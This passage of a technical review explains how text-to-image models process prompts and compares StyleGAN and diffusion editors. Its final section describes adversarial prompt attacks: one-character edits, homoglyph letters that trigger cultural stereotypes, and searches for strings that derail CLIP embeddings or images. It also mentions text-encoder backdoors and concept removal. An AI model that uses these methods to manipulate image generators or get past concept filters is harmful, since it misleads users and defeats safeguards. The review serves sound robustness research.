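The difference between the predictions points towards images for which this ratio is high, which are images more typical of the caption than of pictures in general. Ho and Salimans stress that this holds exactly only for perfect predictions. With a real network, the difference may not correspond to any classifier.

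In Rombach and colleagues' test on everyday captions, a guidance scale of only 1.5 improved the FID from 23.31 to 12.63. Stronger guidance also makes the pictures less varied (*Generative Models*, 2026), much as truncation does in StyleGAN-T. With guidance, each step takes two predictions instead of one.

### Negative prompts

A negative prompt names what the user doesn't want, such as "blurry". The software puts it in the place of the empty prompt, and the guidance formula pushes the estimate away from it. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) writes this as

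ε̂ = ε⁺ + φ · (ε⁺ − ε⁻)

ε⁺ is the prediction for the wanted text, ε⁻ is the prediction for the unwanted text, and φ is again *s* − 1. With 0.3 for the prompt, 0.4 for "blurry" and φ at 6.5, the estimate is 0.3 + 6.5 × (−0.1) = −0.35. With an empty prompt it was 0.95. If the two texts lead to the same prediction, the bracket is zero and guidance has no effect on that number.

Raising the prediction for "blurry" by 0.02 lowers the estimate by 0.13, almost as much as the same change in the main prompt's prediction would move it. So if an interface adds a hidden negative prompt, whoever wrote it has a strong influence on the picture.

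### From one text encoder to several

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a single text encoder, the version of CLIP called CLIP-L. Stable Diffusion 2 replaced it with a larger encoder from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and lengthened each token's vector from 768 to 1,024 numbers. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) kept CLIP-L, added the much larger CLIP-G, and joined their two vectors for each token end to end, which gives 2,048 numbers. Its U-Net also receives one pooled vector from CLIP-G that represents the whole prompt. GigaGAN's text input is likewise split into a vector for the sentence and vectors for the tokens.

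In a user study, people chose SDXL's images far more often than those of older versions. The base model received 36.9% of the votes and a version with an extra refinement stage received 48.4%, compared with 7.9% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The improvement can't all be attributed to the text encoders, because the U-Net had also tripled in size. FID and CLIP scores did not reflect this preference, which is another reason to be careful about using CLIP to evaluate images.

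SDXL is steered by numbers as well as text. Stable Diffusion 1.5 sometimes crops a cat's head out of the picture, which Podell and colleagues attribute to the random cropping of its training images. They gave SDXL the crop coordinates as an extra input during training. Setting these coordinates to zero when generating an image keeps the subject in the frame, so the user doesn't have to describe the framing in the prompt.

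Stable Diffusion 3 uses three frozen text encoders. Esser and colleagues kept CLIP-L and CLIP-G and added T5-XXL, a language model whose encoder has 4.7 billion parameters. During training, they dropped each encoder's output 46.3% of the time. If the drops were independent, all three outputs were missing in about 10% of cases (0.463³), which would also provide the training without a prompt that guidance needs.

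Because of this training, the model also works without T5. Esser and colleagues compared versions with and without T5, where a 50% win rate would mean T5 made no difference. The version without T5 won 50% of comparisons on visual appeal, 46% on following the prompt, and 38% on written text inside the picture. T5 also helped with very detailed prompts. For ordinary prompts, the two CLIP encoders evidently supply most of what the model needs, so a weakness in CLIP could still matter in this newer design.

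GenEval, an automatic test of whether requested objects appear with the right number, colour and position, shows how far prompt-following improved across these versions. Esser and colleagues report these scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Text encoders | Overall | Right colour on right object | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP-L | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
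| SDXL | CLIP-L, CLIP-G | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, largest version | CLIP-L, CLIP-G, T5-XXL | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Training captions also affect how well a model follows a prompt, so this can't simply be credited to the encoders. In another experiment, the same team trained two smaller models that differed only in their captions. One used the original captions, and the other used an equal mix of these and captions from a vision-language model, a program that describes pictures. The mix raised the score for putting the right colour on the right object from 11.75% to 24.75% and the score for position from 6.5% to 18%, though the score for single objects fell slightly. So a model may ignore a phrase because its training captions rarely used similar ones, even if the encoder represents the phrase well.

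Later open models also use multiple text encoders. In *Tuning Just Enough*, a paper on backdoors in text encoders, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) count two encoders in FLUX and four in HiDream-I1, a 2025 model. They name Llama 3.1 among the language models now used as text encoders. Language models such as T5 and Llama learn mainly from text, so their vectors aren't already matched to images as CLIP's are, and the denoising network has to learn that connection.

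### When text and image update each other

Stable Diffusion 3 also replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a denoising network that cuts the compressed array into patches and treats each patch as a token. According to *ResDiT* (2025), these networks scale up more effectively than U-Nets, and FLUX uses one too. A 1024 × 1024 picture has a compressed array of 128 × 128 positions, which 2 × 2 patches divide into 4,096 image tokens.

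In cross-attention, only the image changes. The network in Stable Diffusion 3 instead puts text tokens and image tokens into one sequence and computes queries, keys and values for all of them:

A = softmax([Q_text, Q_image] [K_text, K_image]ᵀ / √d)

In *joint attention*, an image token can still draw on the vector for "dog", but that vector can now also draw on the image tokens where a dog is forming. Image tokens can also draw on each other, as can text vectors. Each layer changes the text vectors, but the changes last for only one denoising step because the next step starts again with the encoders' original vectors.

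Text and image vectors differ in kind, so Esser and colleagues gave each its own learned matrices and let the two kinds of vector interact only in the attention calculation. In a comparison on 12 million captioned pictures, a transformer with joint attention and one shared set of matrices did worse than a transformer with cross-attention. With separate matrices, joint attention beat both on FID, CLIP score and validation loss, which is the loss on pictures held back from training. The advantage therefore came from combining joint attention with separate matrices, and the experiment doesn't show that letting the text vectors change is enough to make a model follow prompts better.

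Both FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use a different recipe for the noise as well, called rectified flow, which *ConceptAttention* (2025) describes. It mixes picture and noise along a straight line:

z_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

The network estimates the direction of this line, ε − x₀, instead of the noise alone. Guidance works as before, but it combines the two estimated directions instead of the two noise predictions. A straight path needs fewer steps. With 5 steps instead of 50, the CLIP score of the largest Stable Diffusion 3 model fell by only 2.7%.

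### A language model that rewrites the prompt

Some tools use a language model to expand the prompt before it reaches the tokenizer. If the user types "a dog on a beach", for example, the language model adds details such as the breed, the light and the camera angle. This model is separate from the text encoder. The encoder may also be a language model, such as T5, but it only turns the text it receives into vectors.

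One reason rewriting could help is that a rewriter produces text similar to the detailed captions used in training. Esser and colleagues describe captions written by people as often simple, with a focus on the main subject and little about the background or composition, so they mixed in the more detailed machine-written ones.

The extra stage makes the effect of an edit harder to trace. A rewriter may correct a misspelling before it reaches the encoder, or interpret it as a different word and build a scene around that word. If the rewriter picks words partly at random, the same request leads to different final prompts. Its output can also exceed CLIP's 75-token limit, in which case the end of the text affects the picture only if the model has another encoder with a higher limit. Chen and colleagues raise the security concern that rewriting tools can insert rare strings that remain in the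 final prompt. Testing such a system requires a record of both the text the user typed and the text that reached the encoders.

### How a word becomes something visible

The attention weights reveal where a token acts, but not what it contributes there. Bae and colleagues studied the second part in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They split the work of each head in two:

Δz = A(z, c) · c · W_OV

A(z, c) contains the attention weights, which set how much each token counts at each position, and *c* contains the text vectors. W_OV, the product of the value matrix and the layer's output matrix, turns text vectors into visual features. The attention weights change from step to step, but W_OV is the same for every prompt and step, so researchers can analyse it without generating any pictures.

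Bae and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate components:

W_OV = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each component links a direction u_i in the space of text vectors to a direction v_i in the space of visual features, with strength σ_i. If a prompt's vectors point strongly along u_i, the head adds more of the feature v_i to the picture.

To find the components behind a concept, they compared pairs of prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". They averaged the token vectors of each prompt and calculated how much the difference changed every component in every head:

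change_i = σ_i · (c_concept · u_i − c_base · u_i)

They then picked the components with the largest changes and multiplied their strength by a chosen factor. A factor of 0 removes them, and a factor above 1 amplifies them. The picture changed when they altered the components, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

In images generated with only the selected components, those for Van Gogh produced his style without the scene, those for neon light produced glowing outlines, and those for nudity produced whole human figures. Some components contributed to several concepts, and Van Gogh shared more of them with Monet than with unrelated concepts.

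In the most demanding test, Bae and colleagues tried to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without retraining it. They removed the top 20% of the relevant components and ran collections of prompts intended to produce nude pictures. A detector found nudity in 4.2% of the pictures from one collection, down from 25.0%, and in 41.1% of those from a harder collection, down from 97.9%. Some other removal methods produced a lower share of nude pictures on the harder collection.

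The selected components don't account for everything, since 41% remained. The study chose them by comparing ordinary prompts, and an adversarial prompt may produce the same content through other components. A fifth of all components is also a large share for a single concept, and removing more than 30% could damage the pictures in general. The study covers only models with cross-attention. Its analysis would not carry over directly to models with joint attention, because their text vectors change from layer to layer.

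The formula suggests why two edits of similar size can have very different effects. An edit that moves the text vectors along a strong component changes the visual features a lot, but a head's contribution hardly changes if the edit moves them in a direction that the head barely uses. This explanation leaves out the attention weights, which an edit can also change.

### What the filler contributes

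*Padding Tone* examines the filler tokens that bring every prompt to a fixed length. The researchers encoded each of 500 prompts with its filler, then replaced either the words' vectors or the filler's vectors with neutral ones from an input that was all filler. They generated 10 pictures for each prompt.

In Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, whose text encoders were frozen during training, neutral filler made almost no difference. Pictures from the filler alone scored little better than pictures from no prompt. The results were different for two models whose text encoders had been trained for image generation. In one, built on a Llama language model, the filler alone produced pictures that matched the prompt better than the words alone did. Most of the information about the prompt was in the filler closest to the words. The first fifth of the filler gave a CLIP score of 0.30,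 and the third fifth gave 0.17.

This seems to conflict with Kim and No's finding that the end marker and filler preserve much of a memorised picture in Stable Diffusion 1.4. But the two experiments divide the prompt differently. Kim and No grouped the end marker with the filler, which in that model consists of copies of the end marker, while *Padding Tone* treats the end marker as a special case. *Padding Tone* also did not test versions 1.4 or 1.5, so Kim and No's result is probably the better guide for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

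Joint attention in FLUX can write information into the filler after encoding, so the team ran a second experiment, making the replacement before every attention layer at every step. Pictures from the filler alone now had a CLIP score of 0.22 with the prompt, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt and 0.10 for no prompt. For a prompt about a raccoon asleep in a cosy living room, the filler alone produced the cosy style but not the scene. The team concludes that the network uses the filler as scratch space for visual information, while the content stays mainly with the words. An analysis of FLUX that looks only at the vectors of the typed words would miss this use of the filler.

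## Which architecture gives the user finer control?

StyleGAN editors offer finer control over the strength of an edit, but only for the kind of picture their GAN has learned to draw. Diffusion editors accept many more kinds of picture and request, but keeping the rest of the picture unchanged takes extra machinery. It helps to split control into four things that researchers can measure separately:

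| Measure | What the user wants | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Range | To edit any subject in any way | Success on unusual pictures and requests |
| Strength | To choose any degree of change | Change in a classifier's output as the setting rises |
| Preservation | To keep everything else as it was | Similarity of the face or outlines before and after |
| Composition | To get several objects and attributes right at once | Share of pictures in which every item is present and correct |

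Measuring preservation without edit strength can mislead, since an editor that hardly changes a photograph also preserves it very well. When Patashnik and colleagues compared StyleCLIP with older StyleGAN editors, they first adjusted every editor to change a classifier's output by the same amount, then compared side effects. At equal strength, one older method could change a person's identity considerably while adding lipstick, whereas StyleCLIP changed little besides the lipstick.

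### Fine adjustment within one domain

StyleCLIP's strength setting α can take any value, and the picture usually changes gradually with it. FFCLIP, the single-network editor by Zhu and colleagues, can also blend two finished edits:

w_c = w_a + λ (w_b − w_a)

If w_a is the code for "aged 10" and w_b is the code for "aged 80", raising λ from 0 to 1 gradually ages the face from 10 to 80, without further training.

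But edits remain within the kind of picture the GAN can draw, and Patashnik and colleagues warn that even there they may fail in areas the generator covers poorly. They also found drastic changes difficult in visually varied image collections. For example, they easily turned tigers into lions but had less success turning them into wolves. The editor's training can narrow the range further. FFCLIP can't change hair colour if none of its training prompts mentioned hair, even though StyleGAN can draw hair in many colours.

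### What inversion does to a photograph

Edits to real photographs also depend on how accurate the inversion is. *DiffusionCLIP* (Kim, Kwon and Ye, 2021) measured how well several methods reconstruct a face before any edit. The mean absolute error was 0.092 for e4e, the encoder StyleCLIP uses, 0.061 for the best GAN method, which runs a slow search for each picture, and 0.020 to 0.024 for a diffusion model. In one portrait, e4e failed to reproduce a hand resting on a cheek, which Kim and colleagues attributed to such poses being rare in the training pictures. Reconstructed churches could look like different buildings.

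*CLIP-Guided StyleGAN Inversion for Text-Driven Real Image Editing* (Baykal, Anees and colleagues, 2023) used a recognition network to compare faces before and after e4e, and the similarity was only 0.49 out of 1. e4e also changed small details, adding an earring to one portrait and removing one from another.

Diffusion models invert a photograph by running their steps backwards. The usual method, DDIM inversion, adds the noise that the network itself predicts instead of random noise:

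x_{t+1} = √ᾱ_{t+1} · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_{t+1}) · ε_θ(x_t, t)

Here x̂₀ is the network's current estimate of the clean picture. Because the procedure has no randomness, running it forwards again almost restores the original. For a 256 × 256 colour picture, the inverted code has 196,608 numbers, compared with 9,216 for a GAN code in W+, which probably leaves more room for unusual details such as the hand.

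### Keeping the layout while the words change

Accurate inversion doesn't by itself make an edit local. If the user changes "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" and starts from the same noise, a text-guided diffusion model may draw a cake with a completely different shape. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, traced much of the layout to the cross-attention maps.

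Their method generates two pictures in parallel from the same noise, one with the old prompt and one with the new. At each step, it copies the attention maps from the old picture into the new one, but keeps the new prompt's values:

output = M_old · V_new

In the earlier example, the token "dog" had a weight of 0.665 at one position. If the user replaces "dog" with "cat", "cat" gets that weight, so the cat should appear where the dog was. If the user adds a phrase instead, the method copies only the maps of the words that both prompts share.

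Copying the maps at every step can preserve too much of the original picture. In one of Hertz and colleagues' examples, a request to turn a bicycle into a car still produced a bicycle. Because the model settles the layout early, the user can stop copying partway through and let the remaining steps adapt the shape. The user can balance preserving the original against making the requested change by choosing what share of the steps use copied maps.

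Prompt-to-Prompt also lets the user adjust the strength of individual words by multiplying a token's attention map by a factor between −2 and 2. In the same example, a factor of 1.5 for "beach" raises its weight from 0.245 to 0.368 and the output for sand from 0.254 to 0.377. The weights of the other words stay the same because the multiplication comes after the softmax. A user can set the amount of snow on a mountain this way, which is hard to specify in a prompt.

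This brings diffusion editing close to StyleCLIP's α, and it works on a much wider range of subjects. But Hertz and colleagues support this with example pictures, which don't show how often the method works or how evenly the effect grows. They also note that the attention maps' low resolution makes very precise local edits difficult, and that the method can't move an object to another place.

### Getting a real photograph back under guidance

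Prompt-to-Prompt works best on pictures the model itself generated. For a photograph, the user must supply a suitable description, and the software must recover the noise. Hertz and colleagues found that DDIM inversion often distorted the picture. A lower guidance scale improved the reconstruction but made large edits harder. As a partial remedy, they used the attention maps to mark the edited region and restored the original picture outside it.

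Guidance causes problems because it amplifies small errors. *Enhancing Text-to-Image Editing via Hybrid Mask-Informed Fusion* (2024) describes a procedure that uses a guidance scale of 1 for inversion and 7.5 for editing. In the earlier guidance example, these scales give a prediction of 0.3 during inversion but 0.95 during editing, so the editing run drifts away from the path that leads back to the photograph.

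*Null-text inversion*, a 2023 method by Mokady and colleagues, corrects this by changing the empty text. The software first records the noisy array at every step of the inversion. It then runs the process forwards with full guidance and, at each step, adjusts the embedding of the empty text to make this difference as small as possible:

‖z*_{t−1} − z_{t−1}(∅_t)‖²

z*_{t−1} is the recorded array, and z_{t−1}(∅_t) is the one that the guided step produces. The software stores the starting noise and one adjusted embedding per step, and reuses them with the edited prompt. As *Noise Map Guidance* (2024) explains, this reduces the gap between the inversion path and the reconstruction path. The model's own parameters stay the same, but every photograph needs its own optimisation.

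The numbers above suggest a shortcut. The guided estimate returns to 0.3 if the adjusted text also leads to a prediction of 0.3, the same as the original prompt's. *Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) therefore skips the optimisation and puts the original prompt in the place of the empty text. During an edit, the formula becomes

ε̂ = ε(old) + s · (ε(new) − ε(old))

Guidance now amplifies only the difference between the two prompts, an idea similar to StyleCLIP's global directions. The shortcut relies on an approximation, so some error can remain.

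Latent diffusion models can also offer continuous settings if developers train them to. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) uses training pictures filtered at different settings, for example with a watercolour filter. The user can then adjust those settings on a photograph. The method adapts null-text inversion by optimising the embedding for "no style change" instead of the empty text. This control covers the styles in its training data, whereas StyleCLIP can calculate a new direction for each prompt.

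### Editors that take the picture as an input

A third approach to preservation is to give the network the source picture along with the text. In *InstructPix2Pix*, Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) trained a diffusion model on a large collection of example edits, which they generated with the language model GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion. The trained editor takes a photograph and an instruction and produces the result in seconds, without inversion or a full description of the picture.

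The user no longer needs to find a wording that reproduces the original, but the editing network has to learn from its examples what an instruction leaves unchanged. "Make it snow" implies white roofs but not new houses, and the method doesn't guarantee that every other detail survives. Because a generator produced the training pairs, the editing network could also learn the generator's mistakes.

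### Direct comparisons between the two families

In DiffusionCLIP, an early direct test, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model for one to seven minutes per prompt. One loss moved the picture in the direction of the text in CLIP's space, and another preserved the original picture. Users could set the strength of the edit by mixing the noise predictions of the original and fine-tuned models.

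Fifty people cast 6,000 votes on edits of 40 portraits. Half were ordinary portraits, and Kim and colleagues chose the other half for their unusual angles, hands or fine details. Four edits were within the usual range of faces (angry, make-up, beard and tanned), and two were outside it (zombie and sketch). This was the share of votes for DiffusionCLIP over StyleCLIP's global directions:

| Portraits | Usual edits | Zombie and sketch |
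|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.1% | 88.9% |
| Difficult | 69.7% | 94.6% |

Diffusion and StyleGAN performed equally well on ordinary portraits with usual edits. Diffusion did better when StyleGAN had trouble reconstructing the photograph or generating the result. In a separate test, DiffusionCLIP preserved identity better than StyleCLIP, with a face similarity of 0.70 compared with 0.35.

The comparison was slightly uneven because DiffusionCLIP's model had trained on CelebA-HQ, the source of the test portraits, while StyleCLIP's GAN had trained on a different collection. DiffusionCLIP also retrained its generator for every edit. Its share for zombie and sketch edits on ordinary portraits fell from 88.9% against StyleCLIP to 71.0% against StyleGAN-NADA, which adapts the GAN to the text. So part of StyleCLIP's weakness on these edits came from leaving the generator unchanged. *Towards Real-time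 Text-driven Image Manipulation with Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2023) also reports that its diffusion editor beat StyleGAN-NADA at matching the text and avoiding irrelevant changes, based on side-by-side judgements on 35 pictures.

Baykal and colleagues reached a different result with CLIPInverter, their own GAN editor. It adds text-controlled layers to e4e, so the prompt influences the search for the edited code. It accepts free-form descriptions after about a week of training on one GPU. They requested 15 facial attributes separately, then in combinations of two or three, and checked the pictures with classifiers. In a combination, every requested attribute had to score above 0.90.

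| Editor | Type | Single attribute | Several attributes | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPInverter | GAN | 61.4% | 41.7% | 97.2 |
| StyleCLIP, global directions | GAN | 33.1% | 11.4% | 82.4 |
| Plug-and-Play | Diffusion | 27.4% | 7.1% | 68.3 |
| DiffusionCLIP | Diffusion | 26.0% | 4.9% | 29.3 |

Here both GAN editors applied the requested attributes more often than the diffusion editors. The diffusion editors had better FID scores, but an editor can score well on FID by changing little. Baykal and colleagues observed this with StyleMC and StyleCLIP's latent optimisation, which people rated as realistic although their edits were mostly too weak. CLIPInverter also benefited from training on descriptions of portraits like those in the test. Its success rate fell to 16.3% on combinations absent from its training data.

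Kim and colleagues asked people which edit they preferred, while Baykal and colleagues mainly counted attributes, so both sets of results can be right. People could prefer a mild, natural-looking edit even if a classifier doesn't detect the intended attribute. Neither study settles the question for latent diffusion with cross-attention, because DiffusionCLIP edits pixels at 256 × 256 and uses CLIP to evaluate the picture during fine-tuning, much as StyleCLIP's mapper does. None of these comparisons meets all the conditions for a like-for-like test, which would need the same training pictures, resolution and photographs for both families, with edits of equal strength.

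### Editing benchmarks in 2026

Recent benchmarks focus on general editors that follow instructions. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) tests several, including GPT-Image-2.5 Flare, Nano Banana 2 and FLUX.2 Max. The differences between such editors depend heavily on the task.

In one group of results in *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026), GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and Qwen-Image-3.0 were within 0.16 points of each other on all five scores. The open editor Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 was 0.3 to 0.7 points behind the best of the three. In another group, GPT-Image-2 led Nano Banana Pro and Qwen-Image-3.0 on all five scores, and the open JoyAI-Image-Edit beat Nano Banana Pro on two.

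*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) found a much wider gap on some groups of tasks, where Nano Banana Pro scored between 1.60 and 4.86 and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 never scored above 1.32. An open editor can thus be close to the leaders on some tasks and fail almost completely on others.

*Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026) tests whether image-editing models can work out a rule from a picture and apply it. Each model produced 2,200 pictures across 11 kinds of task. Depending on the measure, Nano Banana Pro scored 48.7 to 53.0, Qwen-Image-Edit 13.4 to 19.0, and FLUX.2 Klein 11.3 to 17.3. The FLUX.2 Klein range covers two versions, one behind an API and one with published weights, whose scores differed by at most half a point.

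These results are weak evidence about which architecture is better. *Image-Space Rule Discovery* warns that differences in its comparison can't be attributed to scale or architecture. A rule-based task tests reasoning as well as control, so a low score doesn't mean that an editor damages the rest of a photograph. Instruction-following scores also don't measure whether an editor can make a smile 10% wider, the kind of adjustment at which StyleGAN editors are strongest.

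### Missing objects and misplaced colours

Composition causes different problems in the two families. A portrait GAN generates one face, so it typically fails by missing one of several attributes. In Baykal and colleagues' test, StyleCLIP succeeded with 33.1% of single attributes. If two attributes succeeded independently at that rate, both would appear in 11.0% of pictures, close to the 11.4% observed for combinations. This comparison is rough because some combinations had three attributes and some attributes are harder than others.

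When asked for a cat and a frog, a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion may leave out the frog entirely, a failure that *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) calls catastrophic neglect. The paper's remedy works during generation and requires no retraining. The software finds each subject token's highest attention value in the picture. If the lowest of these values is below a required minimum, the software adjusts the noisy array to raise it. The minimum rises from 0.05 at the start to 0.5 after 10 steps and 0.8 after 20.

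With this correction, both animals appeared in the example, and their attention maps showed where they were. Without it, the picture contained no frog, so the map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant regions. Weak attention is at least part of the problem, since strengthening it can bring the object back. Missing objects are also a problem for Prompt-to-Prompt, because copying the map of an object that isn't in the original picture gives the editor no reliable location for a replacement.

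An object can also appear with another object's colour. *Divide & Bind Your Attention for Improved Generative Semantic Nursing* (2023) shows a car that should be pink but has a partly green front, the colour meant for a balloon. The method adds a binding loss, which encourages the attention for a colour to fall on the right object. This visibly improved the example but changed the scores only slightly. The paper attributes the small change to current measures being too coarse, since a partly pink car can still pass as a pink car. If so, an automatic test may miss some colour errors that a user would notice.

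Newer generators have reduced these errors. In the GenEval results above, the largest Stable Diffusion 3 model was far better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 at colours and positions, but it still failed most of the position tests. The newest model in those results is from 2024, so they don't measure how often FLUX.2 or GPT-Image-2 makes the same mistakes. Editing scores don't measure this either, because an editing model often starts from a photograph that already contains the objects in the right colours.

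## Can a few changed characters or words change the picture?

Changing one or two characters can change the picture, at least in generators that use CLIP to encode the prompt. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, searched for the one-character change that would move a caption's CLIP embedding furthest. On average, that change reduced the embedding's cosine similarity to the original from 1 to 0.56, and changing two characters reduced it to 0.33. The images Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the altered captions also matched the original captions less well. The CLIP score fell from 0.315 to 0.275 after one change and 0.230 after two. These are close to worst cases because software picked the characters, and an ordinary typo usually has less effect.

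### Why one character matters

People read a misspelt word as almost the same word because most of its letters are right, but a tokenizer only matches strings. It has a single token for "beach", with its own learned vector, but a wrong letter in the middle usually makes it split the word into shorter tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the encoder then receives several unrelated vectors instead of the original one. The encoder can recover the meaning only if its training captions contained similar misspellings, which is plausible for common spelling mistakes but much less so for a stray symbol inside a word.

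The position of the change matters too. A typo in the first word can alter every later vector from CLIP's text encoder. A string added at the end leaves the original words' vectors unchanged but affects the end marker and the filler, which held much of the picture's structure in Kim and No's experiment on memorised prompts. This may be how a few added characters can change a picture. Classifier-free guidance then amplifies the difference.

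Some typos, such as a stray capital letter, have no effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5 because the tokenizer first converts the prompt to lower case.

### Letters that only look the same

The Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capital A look identical on screen, but Unicode, the standard for encoding text, gives each its own number. A tokenizer therefore treats them as different characters. Such lookalikes are called homoglyphs, and a user who pastes in a prompt from elsewhere is unlikely to notice them.

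Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, replaced one letter in an unimportant word, such as an article, with one from another script. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator. When the prompt asked for a sunny city, a Greek letter led DALL-E 2 to draw Greek architecture, and two of the four pictures looked like Athens. When the prompt asked for a photo of an actress, letters from Korean, Indian or Arabic scripts changed the facial features, clothing and jewellery to match cultural stereotypes.

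To measure this in Stable Diffusion, the team wrote 30 prompts about people, buildings and other subjects such as food. They generated pictures with and without the foreign letter from the same starting noise, and compared both with a text that named the expected culture:

relative bias = average of (S_with − S_without) / S_without

S is the cosine similarity between the picture and a text such as "a small Greek town", as measured by a separately trained version of CLIP. If the letter raises S from 0.20 to 0.25, the relative bias is 25%. The Greek letter mainly affected pictures of buildings. The Korean and African letters strongly affected pictures of people, the Arabic letter affected all three groups of prompts, and the Cyrillic letter had the weakest effect overall. DALL-E 2 showed a similar pattern, but its figures are less reliable because users could not fix the starting noise.

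The cause appears to be the text encoder. Struppek and colleagues added the difference between CLIP's embeddings of Latin and non-Latin characters to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt. The pictures took on similar cultural features, although the prompt contained no foreign letter. The team also tested how strongly CLIP associates each script with words for its culture. The effect sizes for five scripts ranged from 1.07 to 1.86 standard deviations, and all were statistically significant. A multilingual version of CLIP, trained on a hundred languages, showed no significant effect. One explanation is that a foreign letter in a mostly English caption usually means the picture relates to that culture, while a multilingual encoder sees the letter in many other contexts. The team did not generate pictures with the multilingual encoder, so its result covers only embeddings.

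As a remedy, they trained a copy of the text encoder to give a prompt with a lookalike letter the same embedding that the original encoder gives the all-Latin version. A second training goal kept the embeddings of ordinary prompts unchanged. The training removed nearly all the measured bias for the five letters it covered, and picture quality stayed about the same (FID was 17.05 before and 17.22 after). They did not aim to cover non-Latin characters in general.

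A simpler defence is to flag or convert non-Latin characters before they reach the tokenizer, but that would inconvenience people whose names or home towns are normally written in another script. The association can also be useful, since someone who types a Greek word may well want a Greek scene. It becomes a problem when a prompt tool or shared prompt collection inserts the letter without the user's knowledge. This attack works on a model as released, whereas using a lookalike letter as a backdoor trigger requires altering the model first.

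### Pushing the embedding away

Software can search for the most damaging change instead of testing particular letters. The search needs a measurable goal. Most of the studies here try either to move the prompt's embedding as far as possible from the original or to make the picture fail a test of what it shows.

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, pursued the first goal. They allowed one extra "word" of five characters and looked for the string that minimised

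cos(τ(x), τ(x′))

Here τ is CLIP's text encoder, *x* is the original prompt and *x′* is the altered one. The search takes little compute because it never runs the image generator. An earlier method the paper cites needed 10,000 generated pictures for each altered prompt.

They tested the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 prompts and 10 pictures per prompt. The measure of success was the CLIP score between each picture and the original prompt:

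| Five added characters | CLIP score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.277 |
| Random | 0.271 |
| Greedy search | 0.255 |
| Gradient-based search | 0.226 |
| Genetic search | 0.203 |

The genetic search keeps the best strings from each round and varies them. Random characters had little effect, so the damage depended on which string was used. The figures are averages over only 20 prompts and do not show what share of the pictures was wrong.

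It can be hard to say why a particular string works. One string found by the search turned a bicycle leaning on a brick wall into something like the robot from the film *WALL-E*, and reduced the CLIP score from 0.293 to 0.217. When Zhuang and colleagues instead added the missing letter or the whole name openly, the score barely changed, which suggests that the string didn't work simply by combining with "wall" to spell the title.

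They also tried to remove one chosen object and keep the rest. To do this, they compared sentences with and without the object and noted which of the embedding's numbers consistently changed in the same direction. The search then looked only at those numbers:

cos(τ(x) ⊙ I, τ(x′) ⊙ I)

*I* is a list of ones and zeros that keeps the selected numbers and blanks out the others. The average similarity between the pictures and the unwanted object fell from 0.229 to 0.186, compared with 0.223 for random characters. In the example pictures, a plate disappears while the apple stays. Such examples are the only evidence that the rest of the scene survives.

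*Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (2024) has the more ambitious goal of making the model produce a particular object or style chosen by the attacker. This is harder with text than with images because an attacker can change every pixel very slightly but can't move partway from one word to another. The method therefore makes gradual changes in embedding space to arrive at an adversarial prompt.

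### Pushing the picture out of its class

The second goal requires running the generator during the search. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, used 1,000 kinds of object from the ImageNet collection. For each, they had a short prompt of the form "a photo of" the object and a longer description written by GPT-4 and checked by people. The search could replace or add words, but it had to keep the noun that named the object. It tried to lower this margin:

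margin = h_y(G(x′)) − max h_i(G(x′)), over all i ≠ y

G(x′) is the picture, *y* is the correct class, and h_i is the score that a CLIP classifier gives to class *i*. When the margin is negative, a wrong class scores higher than the correct one. Because words can't change gradually, the search fills each open position with a weighted mixture of words, adjusts the weights, and finally picks actual words. Two further terms reward fluent text and similarity to the original prompt.

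Du and colleagues counted successes as a share of the 1,000 classes:

| Prompts | Random changes | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Long | 41.4% | 81.2% |

For short prompts, the search therefore adds only 12 percentage points to what random changes achieve, so most of the headline figure is not due to the search. It makes much more difference for long prompts. The results also omit the failure rate for unaltered prompts, so some of these failures might have happened anyway. CLIP is again both the text encoder and the model used to judge the images, so some of the failures may be errors in CLIP's judgment rather than in the images.

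The paper's explanation of why the pictures failed is more useful. In many cases, the object named by an added noun replaced the original one. Objects take shape at different speeds during denoising, and Du and colleagues propose that the faster one sets the outline and the slower one may then never appear. In other cases, two objects merged, as when a salmon and a feather became a feather in the shape of a salmon. To test this, the team started a picture with the salmon prompt and switched to the feather prompt after the first few steps. The feather took on the salmon's outline. Switching from the salmon prompt to "magician" instead produced nothing like a magician, which suggests that objects merge when their rough shapes are similar.

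The pictures also varied with word order, even for a list such as a cat, clogs and a pistol, which describes the same scene in any order. Many of these failures resemble the compositional errors that diffusion models make without any attacker.

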